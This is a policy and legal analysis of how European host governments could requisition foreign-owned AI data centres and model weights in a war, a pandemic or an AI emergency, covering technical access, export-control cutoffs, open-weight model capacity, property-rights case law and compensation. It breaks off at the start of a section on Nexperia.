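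The army may not need a copy of the weights, because ministers could order the developer to run the model for the army for six months and let it keep the weights. That would also suit vaccine researchers, who need a model's answers more than its weights. In an AI emergency, investigators might need to examine the weights directly, but they could do so on the developer's machines if those were still safe to use. The case for demanding a copy is strongest in a long war, when the army would want the model to keep working even if the developer, or the American government, later cut off access.

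## What a government would control after taking over a cluster

A valid order gives officials the right to enter a data centre and use what they find there. In practice, they would need increasing help from the owner as they moved from controlling the building to running the software.

Suppose a host government takes over a site like the one Nscale plans at Sines, in Portugal, where an American cloud company rents every chip. The site will start with 12,600 Nvidia GB300 chips drawing about 20 megawatts, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. That is large by Nscale's current standards. The company had 50,000 active chips across seven sites in November, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026).

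### The door and the power supply

A government could take physical control of a cluster without the owner's help. Police could probably secure the building within an hour or so. After that, nobody could remove a server without permission, and the government could stop the machines by shutting off both the grid supply and the backup generators.

Keeping the machines running is harder. At 20 megawatts, the site uses 480 megawatt-hours a day. If the grid failed, diesel generators burning roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour would need about 120,000 litres a day, or three to four road tankers. A wartime government could give the site priority for fuel, but it would still need people who know the cooling plant, because chips like these shut themselves down within minutes if the cooling stops.

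Officials who want to use the cluster should leave everything switched on. A running server has already unlocked its disks and loaded its software. After a restart it needs keys and permissions again, and those may have to come from another country.

### The servers

The government would hold the chips, which can run anyone's software. Technicians can often replace the disks and install a new operating system without the owner's help. But many servers start only software with an approved digital signature, and the tenant may have set its own passwords on the components that manage the machine. Officials might then need help from the manufacturer, which is probably also foreign.

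A government that wiped the servers on the first day would gain the chips but destroy customers' data and any model weights stored there.

Moving the machines to an army base is rarely realistic. GB300 chips usually come in racks of 72, so 12,600 of them fill 175 racks. Each rack needs liquid cooling and, based on the Sines figures, more than 100 kilowatts of power.

### The control plane

The easiest way for the government to get computing time is for the tenant to create an account for it and assign, say, 2,500 chips to that account. An engineer in either Seattle or Sines could do this in an afternoon, and everyone else's work could continue on the other chips.

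Without the tenant, officials would have to build their own control plane on wiped machines. The software is freely available, and a skilled team might have a few servers working in days. Getting thousands of chips to work as one machine would probably take weeks, because the team would have to configure the network that links them.

The company that owns the chips may not have a login it can give the government. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the value of Nscale's contracts, according to EconoTimes. Those two American customers may well control who can use most of Nscale's machines.

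Officials also have to decide early what to do about the fibre lines. If they leave the lines connected, the tenant can lock them out or delete files from abroad. Cutting the lines would block remote commands, but also the logins, licence checks and keys that the machines need from abroad. Some systems would stop at once and others would run until their next check. Officials could instead filter the traffic, but it is encrypted, so they would struggle to distinguish a message that renews a permission from one that cancels it.

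### The encryption keys

Careful developers encrypt stored weights, which makes the file look like random data. A typical encryption key is 256 bits long, with about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, so nobody can find it by trying them all. The developer often keeps the key in a separate key service, which may be in another country, and the servers request it when they load the model. Officials holding the disk would have the whole file but couldn't run the model without the key.

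Ordinary encryption has a gap, because a server has to decrypt the weights to use them. While the model is running, an administrator with enough access to the machine could in principle read them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The chips keep data encrypted or otherwise sealed off in memory, even from the machine's administrators, and they can prove to somebody far away what software they are running. The proof is called remote attestation, and it works roughly like this:

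1. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of software that the developer has approved.
4. If both are in order, the service sends the key in a form that only the sealed environment can open.

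If the government loaded its own software to read the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match and the key service would not send the key, even if the government had the hardware and an administrator's password. Not every cluster uses this protection, and manufacturers don't promise that it will withstand every attack by someone who has the hardware and plenty of time. But a government planning for a crisis that might last weeks should assume that it won't get readable weights this way.

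Confidential computing could also make a deal with the developer easier. The developer could run its model for the army in a sealed environment, so that the army gets the answers, the developer keeps the weights secret, and the cloud company can't read the intercepted messages the army is analysing. The developer would have to agree to this, or at least comply.

### The people who run it

The site's technicians can replace a failed pump or a broken server, but maintaining the control plane requires engineers who may be abroad and hard for the government to compel.

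How much the government needs both groups depends on whether it wants to train a model or run one. Training a large model uses thousands of chips as one machine, so a single fault can stop the whole run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. Faults disrupt a finished model much less, because each copy needs only a few chips and a fault stops only that copy. A government with 20 borrowed engineers could plausibly keep hundreds of copies of a model running, but it would be unwise to promise ministers that the same team could train a new one.

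### What the owner can do from a distance

As long as the machines are connected, the tenant or developer can revoke logins, withhold keys, stop programs or delete files. Destroying the key makes an encrypted copy of the weights useless in a moment, so the tenant or developer doesn't need to erase terabytes of data.

The developer also has little reason to hesitate before deleting the cluster's copy of its model weights. Unlike a shipowner who sinks a ship to keep the navy from requisitioning it, the developer would still have other copies. Access could even be cut off without the developer deciding to do it, because security software can lock accounts automatically after a suspected break-in, and a police raid could set off the same alarms as a burglary.

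To keep the weights intact and accessible, an emergency order would have to prohibit the company from deleting, moving or altering them, and require it to keep logins and keys working and turn off automatic lockouts. British emergency regulations could do all of this, and a French freeze arguably covers deletion already.

The timing of the order matters as much as its wording. Officials should serve it on the tenant and the developer before anyone enters the building, because an engineer could destroy the key before a lawyer in California has read the order.

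The host state would struggle to enforce the order against a developer with no presence there, and even a prison sentence wouldn't recover the key. The order also couldn't release an American company from its duty to obey American law.

### How Washington withdrew two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

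Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It complied, but argued that the technique was narrow and had uncovered only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The US government wrote to the company that controlled access, and the models became unavailable in every country at once. It didn't need to seize any buildings, chips or cables. According to Anthropic, the order made no exception for allies, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

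Suppose Britain had already requisitioned a cluster to run Fable 5 for its army. British officials would have been foreign nationals, and so would any British engineers at Anthropic whom ministers had ordered to help. Anthropic would have had to disobey one government or the other. It would almost certainly have obeyed the US government, because its headquarters and most of its assets are in the United States.

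The order showed how quickly a government can lose a model that depends on the developer's continued permission. The episode doesn't prove that the United States can take back weights that a host government already holds, because a readable copy on an isolated British cluster would have kept working.

A future order could be easier for Washington to issue. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and wrote that companies need to consider how they would check users' nationality. A developer that could do so reliably might cut off only foreigners, which would avoid much of the disruption at home. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, treated the American power to cut off access as an investment risk for provinces that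 are betting on data centres. European governments that count on using a local cluster in a crisis face the same risk.

### How many chips a model needs

A host government that had the chips but not the developer's cooperation could still run an open-weight model. This takes surprisingly few chips.

A model's file size is its number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, 1 terabyte at one byte, and half a terabyte at half a byte. Real files are somewhat larger, partly because compressed formats store extra scaling numbers. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, and TrustList's *Ergo* gives its size in three formats. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the chipmaker AMD (2026) puts its file at about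 1.56 terabytes.

An Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes. Some of that memory has to hold the text the model is working on, so the number of chips needed is higher than the model's size divided by the memory per chip.

| Model and storage format | File size | Chips needed to hold the file | Practical number | Share of 12,600 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
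| Ergo, about half a byte per weight | 626 GB | 3 | 8 or fewer | 0.06% or less |
| Ergo, about one byte per weight | 1.17 TB | 5 | 8 | 0.06% |
| Ergo, two bytes per weight | 2.22 TB | 8 | 16 | 0.13% |
| Kimi K3, mostly half a byte per weight | 1.56 TB | 6 | 8 | 0.06% |

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular open-source program for running models, confirms the last row. It found that Kimi K3 barely fits on one eight-chip B300 server and needs at least 16 of the older B200 chips. A trillion-weight model can run on older hardware still. The guide for Kimi K2.6, an earlier and smaller model from Moonshot AI, uses a single server of H200 chips.

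At eight chips per copy, a site like Sines could run 1,575 copies of Kimi K3. Narvik could run far more. Fenstad reports that builders are due to finish three buildings there with 100 megawatts of capacity in 2027. At the same ratio of chips to megawatts as Sines, that would power about 63,000 chips.

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how large the models are. But even a model with 10 trillion weights, stored as compactly as Ergo's smallest version, would take up about 5.7 terabytes and fit on three of these servers. An order for a whole site is therefore far too broad if the government only wants to use a model for a few hundred analysts.

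In vLLM's tests, 16 GB300 chips produced 370 tokens a second for a single user. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so this is around 280 words a second. The whole site could run 787 such groups and produce 25 billion tokens a day, or more if each group served several users at once. Amazon sells Ergo's output at $3 per million tokens, so 25 billion would cost about $75,000. A health ministry that only wanted a model to read scientific papers would do better to buy the service than to requisition Sines. Chips are worth requisitioning for work that the government can't send to a foreign company, or for large simulations that a language model can't do.

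### How far behind the frontier an open-weight model would leave it

A government could start using an open-weight model soon after it had a few servers running. Kimi K3, for example, takes about 21 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second, though a sensible government would store a copy beforehand in case its undersea cables were cut. It could use the model to translate intercepted messages, write and repair software, summarise medical research or look for weaknesses in its own networks. It could also train the model further on its own data.

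The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones on most public tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

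Other tests suggest a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

The gap is widest on long tasks. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo against other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2:

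| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding test (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 78.7 |
| Public science test (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 |
| Amazon's private tests of very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 |

Amazon, which developed Ergo and invests in Anthropic, ran these tests. But the difference on very long tasks is too large to be explained by a favourable choice of questions. Ergo would be useful to a government's analysts and programmers, but it would be a poor replacement for Fable 5.2 on work that the model has to complete alone.

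In a war, a NATO army might refuse to trust a Chinese model with secret work, even on an isolated cluster, so it would realistically have to use Ergo and accept a lag of about six months. Ergo might also take longer to set up, because Amazon designed it to run best on Amazon's own chips, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). After a year without newer models, the army would be roughly 18 months behind.

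In a pandemic, the lag would matter much less, because the government wouldn't be facing an adversary with a better model. Researchers could also keep using closed models for most of their work, unless the home state withdrew them.

Being a few months behind the frontier could do the most harm in an AI emergency. If the attacker were a frontier system, defenders using an open-weight model would be weaker at the long, independent tasks that a serious cyberattack involves. But they could run perhaps a thousand copies in parallel to search for flaws, and no company or foreign government could switch the model off partway through.

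## Compensation, human rights and treaty protection for a foreign owner

A host government that takes over a foreign company's cluster owes the compensation its own law provides, which ranges from the full amount under the Norwegian and Swedish constitutions to possibly nothing under British emergency regulations. International law gives a foreign owner some further protection. The company itself can sue the host state under the European Convention on Human Rights, but only the company's home government can bring an international claim under most commerce treaties and the customary rules on foreigners' property.

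### The Convention's right to property

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. Britain, Norway and every EU member state have accepted it. It covers every "natural or legal person", so an American company can complain on the same terms as a British one. The company must first try the host country's courts, then apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg within four months of the final decision.

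The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself what counts as a possession. According to its *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), the term isn't limited to physical goods, and an interest can qualify even if domestic law doesn't call it property. A tenant's right to use somebody else's chips would almost certainly qualify. Model weights probably would too, even if an English court decided that they weren't "property" under the Civil Contingencies Act. Future income counts only if the company has already earned it or has an enforceable claim to it.

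How much a government must pay depends partly on whether it has deprived the owner of the property or only controlled its use. Deprivation includes taking title and measures that have the same effect in practice. When the Greek navy built a base on private land and left the owners unable to use or sell it, the European Court of Human Rights treated this as expropriation, even without a formal order. A state controls use when it restricts what the owner can do with the property, for example by freezing a bank account or revoking a business licence.

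A six-month requisition of chips would probably be control of use, since the owner would keep title and get the chips back. It would look more like deprivation if the government kept renewing the order until the chips were obsolete.

An order to destroy a dangerous system might also count as control of use. The Court classified the slaughter of a Belgian company's brucellosis-infected cattle that way. It found no violation even though Belgium refused to compensate the company, which had broken animal health rules. An AI developer that had ignored safety rules could expect a similar ruling.

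Any interference with property must have a clear basis in law, serve the public interest and strike a "fair balance" between the community's needs and the owner's rights. The Court considers whether the owner could challenge the measure, how long it lasted and what the state paid. If the state deprives the owner of the property, it must normally pay a sum reasonably related to the property's value, though not always the full market price. If the state only controls the property's use, a failure to pay compensation is just one factor in the balance.

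The owner's behaviour and the law in force when it invested also matter. In a Lithuanian case about Covid-19, the Court took into account that two companies had tried to make excessive profits from the emergency. In a Swedish case, it accepted that the state could revoke a mining licence without compensation because the law already allowed this when the owner invested. A company that opened a cluster in France after the 2023 reform could hardly claim that a requisition was unforeseeable, but it could argue that French law had also led it to expect payment.

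### One server in Bulgaria

The European Court of Human Rights case closest to the requisition of a computing cluster concerns a single server, which Bulgarian police seized from Lazar Pendov in June 2010 while investigating other people for putting a copyrighted book online. They kept the server for seven and a half months and never examined it. Pendov's website about Japanese animation, which had been getting 500 to 600 users a day, stopped working, and he could restore only a minimal version from old archives.

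In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights treated the Bulgarian authorities' retention of Pendov's server as control of the use of property and found a violation. The court noted that the authorities could have copied the information they needed and returned the server. But it dismissed Pendov's claim for financial loss.

This would help a cloud company whose chips sat unused in an army warehouse. It is more awkward for the developer of a secret model, because copying the data, the milder option in Pendov's case, would do that developer the most damage.

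### An advantage for foreigners

The Convention allows a state to deprive an owner of property only under conditions that include "the general principles of international law". When the member governments approved the text in 1952, they recorded that these principles required a state to compensate non-nationals whose property it expropriated. The Court relied on that history in *James and Others v. The United Kingdom*, a 1986 case about houses in central London, and held that British owners could not use the principles against Britain.

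An American owner has a stronger claim to compensation than a British one, but could easily lose that advantage. The 1952 statement covers expropriation, which may not include temporary requisition. And if the chips belong to a British subsidiary, their owner is a British company, even if an American parent holds all its shares.

### Suspending the right in an emergency

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state derogate from, or partly suspend, some rights, including the right to property, during a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The state must notify the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, and can go only as far as the situation strictly requires. Ukraine included property rights in its derogation after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

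An invasion of the host state clearly meets the threshold for derogation, but a war on another ally's territory might not. Ten countries derogated because of Covid-19. Britain, Norway, France and Germany did not, so they would struggle to argue that they had to derogate to requisition computing time for vaccine researchers. An AI-driven attack that stopped electricity and payments across a country would probably qualify, but a worrying result in a developer's safety tests would not.

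Derogation would be of limited help to a government. The fair balance test already allows for emergencies, and a state that could pay afterwards would struggle to show that never paying was strictly necessary. In 2004 the House of Lords quashed Britain's derogation for detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial, partly because the policy left out equally dangerous British citizens. A derogation aimed only at foreign-owned chips would invite the same objection.

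Article 15 also requires the measures to be consistent with the state's other international obligations. A state that derogates would therefore still be bound by a treaty promise to pay American owners.

### The factory in Palermo

The leading case on such a promise is the International Court of Justice's *Elettronica Sicula S.D.A. (ELSI)* (1989). ELSI was an Italian company that made electronic components at a plant in Palermo with just under 900 workers. The American company Raytheon owned it, partly through a subsidiary.

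ELSI made too little money to cover its debts. After a year of looking for an Italian partner, Raytheon planned to close the plant and sell the assets in an orderly way. The assets had a book value of 18.6 billion lire, but a quick sale might have brought in only 10.8 billion, less than the 13.1 billion ELSI owed.

On 29 March 1968, ELSI sent dismissal letters to its employees. Three days later, the mayor of Palermo requisitioned the plant for six months. Workers occupied it, and ELSI filed for bankruptcy before the end of April, saying the requisition had deprived it of control of the plant and of ready cash. A state-controlled company later bought the plant.

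The prefect, a senior state official, took 16 months to annul the mayor's order after ELSI appealed. An Italian court then awarded damages for the loss of use of the plant, but nothing was left for Raytheon after the bankruptcy.

The United States took up Raytheon's case in 1987 under a 1948 treaty with Italy and a supplement from 1951. It argued that Italy had broken several promises:

- to let American companies control and manage their Italian businesses
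- to protect American property, which Italy had failed to do by tolerating the occupation and taking 16 months over the appeal
- not to take property without due process and prompt, just compensation
- not to subject American companies to arbitrary or discriminatory measures
- to let them own and dispose of real estate

A chamber of five judges rejected every claim by four votes to one. They accepted that a requisition of this kind would normally remove much of an owner's right to control and manage its business. But they found that the United States hadn't proved that the mayor's requisition caused Raytheon's loss, because it hadn't shown that Raytheon could otherwise have carried out its orderly sale. The creditors might not have cooperated, the dismissed workers had claims of their own, and the Italian courts had found ELSI insolvent or past saving.

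Italy had not "taken" the plant either. The order was for a limited period and open to appeal, so it could be a taking only if it significantly deprived Raytheon of its interest in the plant. The judges thought this might have happened if ELSI had stayed solvent while the authorities extended the order and delayed the appeal.

The judges held that an order could be unlawful in Italy without being arbitrary under the treaty. To be arbitrary, an act had to show a wilful disregard of due process and at least surprise "a sense of juridical propriety". The judges also found that it wasn't unreasonable for the mayor to try to address the situation in Palermo.

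Judge Stephen Schwebel, an American, dissented. He pointed out that ELSI's solvency depended mainly on Raytheon, which had plenty of money and was ready to provide enough cash for the sale. He also considered the requisition arbitrary, partly because it could not have achieved its stated aims.

Schwebel's argument about solvency is persuasive, and even the majority's reasoning is less favorable to host governments than the result suggests. Microsoft isn't close to bankruptcy, and a cloud company with signed contracts could show fairly precisely what it had lost. A host that kept renewing its order while an appeal was pending would also come close to the judges' own example of a taking. The company would need patience, though, since the ruling came 21 years after the requisition.

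### Which treaties protect American owners

American companies have much weaker treaty protection in Britain than in Germany or France. The United States has no modern investment treaty with Britain, and their main commercial treaty dates from 1815.

| Host state | Main treaty with the United States | Rule on taking property | Who can bring an international claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Commerce convention, 1815 | None specifically on expropriation; a general promise to protect traders | The US government |
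| Norway | Friendship, commerce and consular rights, 1928 | Due process and just compensation | The US government |
| Ireland | Friendship, commerce and navigation, 1950 | Due process and just compensation | The US government, at the International Court of Justice |
| Germany | Friendship, commerce and navigation, 1954 | Public benefit, due process and just compensation | The US government, at the International Court of Justice |
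| Netherlands | Friendship, commerce and navigation, 1956 | Public interest, due process and just compensation | The US government, at the International Court of Justice |
| France | Convention of establishment, 1959 | Public purpose and just compensation | The US government, at the International Court of Justice |
| Poland | Business and economic relations, 1990 | Public purpose, due process and prompt, adequate and effective compensation | The company itself, through arbitration |

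Denmark has a post-war treaty like Ireland's, and the Baltic states have investment treaties more like Poland's. Sweden and Portugal have no modern treaty of either kind with the United States. As a British company, Nscale would also have no bilateral investment treaty to use against Norway.

Who can bring a treaty claim, shown in the table's last column, may matter more than the wording on compensation. An American company in Poland could start arbitration itself. In Germany, it would have to persuade the American government to sue an ally, possibly while the two countries were fighting a war together. If the American government had approved of the requisition, it probably wouldn't bring the claim.

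The post-war treaties also contain an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a state's essential security interests. In 2003 the International Court of Justice considered the same wording in a treaty between the United States and Iran. The court decided for itself whether American attacks on Iranian oil platforms had been necessary, and concluded that they had not. A host that could easily have rented the chips would therefore have a weak defence. A host would have a better case for taking chips during an invasion, or for disconnecting a cluster that was attacking its power grid, than for using them in a pandemic.

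It is less clear whether the exception also excuses a state from paying compensation. Arbitrators disagreed about this when they applied a similar clause after Argentina's 2001 financial crisis. The owner's best argument is that even if the state needed to take the chips, it did not need to withhold compensation.

### Norway's claim against the United States

Where no treaty protects the owner, as in Britain, the owner's government can rely on customary international law. The most useful precedent is *Norwegian Shipowners' Claims* (1922), which Norway won at the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The case concerned 15 contracts under which American shipyards were to build ships for Norwegian buyers during the First World War.

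The United States entered the war in April 1917. On 3 August, its Emergency Fleet Corporation, a state-owned company, requisitioned almost all the larger merchant ships under construction in American yards. The order covered 437 steel vessels, so it didn't single out Norwegians. Norway sent a mission led by the explorer Fridtjof Nansen to negotiate. On 6 October, the chairman of the US Shipping Board told Nansen that the United States would keep title to the ships.

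The United States agreed that it owed compensation but argued that it had taken only "physical property", meaning hulls and materials. It offered about $2.7 million. Norway wanted $13.2 million, or roughly $18 million with interest.

The tribunal held that the United States had taken the contracts themselves. The Fleet Corporation had told the yards to refuse further payments from the Norwegian buyers and to finish the ships for the government under the existing plans. It had also kept the benefit of almost $2.5 million that the buyers had already paid. Under American law, "property" included contractual rights, so the United States had to pay for their value.

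Builders never laid keels for three of the ships, but the buyers still received $205,000 each for their construction contracts.

That reasoning would help a company that had reserved computing capacity in an unfinished data centre. Suppose Norway took over the Narvik site shortly before Microsoft's rental began and told Nscale to finish the halls for the army. Norway might say that it had requisitioned only Nscale's chips. Microsoft, or the American government on its behalf, could respond by citing the case that Norway itself brought.

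The tribunal accepted that the United States could take the contracts for public use during the war, but found no good reason for it to keep the ships after the peace treaty of June 1919. The award of $11,995,000, which included interest for the five years since October 1917, was nearly four and a half times the American offer.

The United States paid about $12.24 million in February 1923, according to the Press Association's *Commandeered Ships*, but refused to treat the ruling as a precedent. It complained that the award placed a heavier burden on governments that requisitioned neutral owners' property. A single arbitration that the losing side rejected as a precedent is a fairly weak basis for a claim today. Norway would still probably find it hard to argue that its shipowners should have lost.

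### Angary

Under the law of war, angary is the right of a state at war to take neutral property within its territory or control when it urgently needs the property, as long as it pays. States have mostly used this right to take ships. In March 1918 the United States relied on it to take over Dutch ships in its ports for use during the war.

Lawyers often discuss the Norwegian case under the same heading. The tribunal said that the taking wasn't a "requisition of neutral property" in the special sense of the laws of war, because the United States was far from any battlefield and had time to make an inventory and arrange payment. A data centre hundreds of kilometres behind the front would be in a similar position.

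If Norway was at war and the United States was still neutral, angary could justify Norway taking an American company's chips, but Norway would owe compensation. Once the United States joined the war on Norway's side, its companies would no longer be neutral, and the ordinary rules on foreigners' property would apply.

The right of angary covers property, and in its modern form it doesn't allow a state to force a ship's neutral crew to work. By analogy, Norway could take the servers but couldn't force the American engineers to run them. The right applies only in an armed conflict, so neither a pandemic nor an AI emergency could trigger it on its own.

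### What six months of computing is worth

The 1922 tribunal valued the contracts at their fair market value on the day of the effective taking and refused to use speculative wartime prices. It also gave little weight to prices that governments had held down by compulsion, so a requisitioning state could not reduce the compensation it owed by forcing prices down. Both points would matter for AI chips, whose rental price could jump in a crisis.

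Suppose a government requisitions 10,000 chips for 182 days. Running around the clock, they would provide 43.68 million chip-hours. A tenant has been renting them for $2.50 per chip-hour under an old contract, and the market rate just before the crisis was $3. The tenant can stop paying while it has no access. The government pays for electricity during the requisition, which saves the owner about $6.6 million. All these prices are assumptions.

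| Loss | Calculation | At the pre-crisis rate of $3 | If the crisis doubles the rate to $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's lost rent, less the electricity it saves | 43.68 million × $2.50, minus $6.6 million | $102.6 million | $102.6 million |
| Tenant's extra cost of renting elsewhere | 43.68 million × the market rate minus $2.50 | $21.8 million | $152.9 million |
| Total | | $124.4 million | $255.5 million |

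At the pre-crisis rate, the total is the market rent minus the cost of electricity. Paying this amount would cover both companies' losses, but the government shouldn't pay all of it to the owner. In the second case, the choice of date more than doubles the bill, and all of the difference belongs to the tenant.

The owner can't also claim for the chips' normal loss of value over the six months, because they would have lost value just as fast with the tenant and the rent already reflects this. The owner could, however, claim for unusual damage, such as that caused by a cooling failure. If the government took two years to pay, simple interest at 6% a year, the rate set for late payment of the Norwegian award, would add $14.9 million to the lower total.

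The tenant's wider losses, such as customers who never return or a new model launched six months late, are much harder to prove. A tribunal would want contracts, accounts and evidence that the requisition caused the losses. Raytheon's case failed on causation. The European Court of Human Rights' treatment of Pendov's case also suggests that wider losses are hard to prove.

Copied weights are harder still to value, because the developer's loss would continue after the government returned the chips. One approach is to estimate the fee the developer would have charged for a licence limited to the government's use. But a developer that never lets its weights leave its control has no such fee to cite. It would do better to get a binding order requiring the government to delete its copy than to rely on compensation.

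### Agreeing on immunity in advance

A 2017 treaty protects Estonian government data stored in Luxembourg from seizure by the host state. Estonia keeps copies of important databases in a data centre there, known as a data embassy, so that the Estonian state could keep working after an invasion or a major cyberattack. The treaty makes the premises inviolable, which means that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's consent. It also protects the equipment and data from search, requisition and seizure for debts.

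The two countries borrowed these protections from diplomatic law but needed a separate treaty because a server room is not a diplomatic mission. Monaco has since made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

An American cloud company would need either the United States to negotiate such a treaty for it or the host's parliament to pass a special law. Either would normally be public, and probably no private AI data centre in Europe has such terms. Saudi Arabia has come closest to offering them, in a 2025 draft law that would let foreign governments, and in some cases companies, use data centres in the country under foreign law.

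An ordinary contract would be much less reliable. During the First World War, British officials promised the Swedish owners of the *Amphitrite* that they would release the ship if it brought an approved cargo. It did, but they refused to let it leave. In 1921 the High Court held that the promise wasn't an enforceable contract, because the government couldn't give up by contract its freedom to act in matters concerning the welfare of the state. A court might also refuse to enforce a minister's letter promising never to requisition a data centre.

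Host governments also have good reasons to refuse full immunity. Luxembourg gave up authority over some racks holding another state's records, whereas Norway would give up authority over a 230-megawatt site that it might need to use in a war or disconnect within minutes in an AI emergency.

A narrower agreement would be easier to defend. The host could keep its powers to shut the site down and to requisition up to a fixed share of the chips, while promising to return the chips by a set date and not to copy weights. It could also agree to name an arbitrator and to set the rent by a formula based on prices in the month before the crisis. In Britain, the limits on requisition would be reliable only if Parliament put them into an Act. Even without an Act, a court or tribunal could refer to a price that both sides had once considered fair.

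## What governments did when they took over companies and supplies in recent crises

Between 2020 and 2026, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France all used emergency or special powers on foreign-owned companies or supplies. None was trying to get AI chips, but the cases show how fast European governments can act, and how often they then found that something they needed was in another country.

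### British Steel: a law passed in a day

Jingye, a Chinese steel group, bought British Steel in 2020. British Steel's works at Scunthorpe in northern England has Britain's last two working blast furnaces. In March 2025 Jingye said British Steel was losing £700,000 a day, turned down a government offer of £500 million towards cleaner furnaces, and began consulting staff about closing the blast furnaces.

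Officials advised ministers on 28 March not to intervene, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026). Three days later they learned that cancelled orders and diverted cargoes had left the steelworks only days from reaching its minimum stocks of raw materials. Ministers then had little time to decide, because a blast furnace that cools down is costly and complicated to restart.

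The UK business department told the National Audit Office that it had no legal power to intervene. Steel isn't one of the supplies whose interruption counts as an emergency under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. The government therefore recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April, and both Houses passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* that day.

Under the act, a minister can direct a steelmaker to keep using assets in England that it has stopped using or might stop using. The directions can cover hiring, payments and the appointment of directors. If the company disobeys, or there is a risk that it will, the minister can do anything with the assets that the company could do. That includes entering the site by force and requiring help from anyone who is there or has dealings with the assets. Disobeying a direction carries up to two years in prison. Ministers can bill the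 company or its parent for their expenses, and the act doesn't oblige them to pay compensation.

Government officials and advisers from the accounting firm EY were in Scunthorpe that evening. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the premises and cut off their access to the company's accounts. British Steel appointed an interim chief executive two days later, and by 22 April it had announced that both furnaces would stay open. Three days after that announcement, the stock of iron ore pellets was still only one day above its minimum.

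Running the works has been harder than taking it over. Steel production missed the weekly plan almost every week until the end of January 2026, and the company had 203 critical jobs to fill. By then the government had spent £377 million, of which £359 million went to British Steel. That is about £1.2 million a day in cash, while the owner had put the company's losses at £700,000 a day. The two figures measure different things, but government control didn't make the works cheaper to run. Working capital alone had reached about £484 million by mid-May, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2026).

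The National Audit Office concluded that the department had intervened without a clear exit strategy. The intervention ended in nationalisation on 16 July 2026, when ministers took ownership using powers from a second act. According to Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026), the minister Blair McDougall apologised to MPs because the transfer had taken effect before Parliament received the regulations. He said the government had acted outside working hours because of commercial and diplomatic sensitivities.

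McDougall also said that the government would appoint an independent valuer in the autumn, who might set the compensation at nil. Jingye says it has invested more than £1.2 billion in the company (Kirka, 2026, *‘British Steel now belongs to the British people’*). In a formal statement, Jingye Steel (2026) complained that it had lost all its rights as a shareholder in April 2025, long before the government took the shares. It said it had begun consultations under an investment treaty and might go to arbitration. Jingye repeated its demand for compensation in August (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*).

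Britain's 1986 treaty with China lets an investor take a dispute over the amount of compensation to arbitration. American investors have no such treaty with Britain, so if Parliament passed the same act for data centres, an American owner would have a weaker international remedy than Jingye has.

A data centre version of the act would also give ministers less control than they got at Scunthorpe. British Steel owned the furnaces, employed the workers and bought the ore, so a minister who could do anything the company could do was able to make steel. A minister with the same power over a data centre operator could open the doors and run the cooling, but might not be able to access the tenant's control plane.

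### Nexperia: an old law and a divided company

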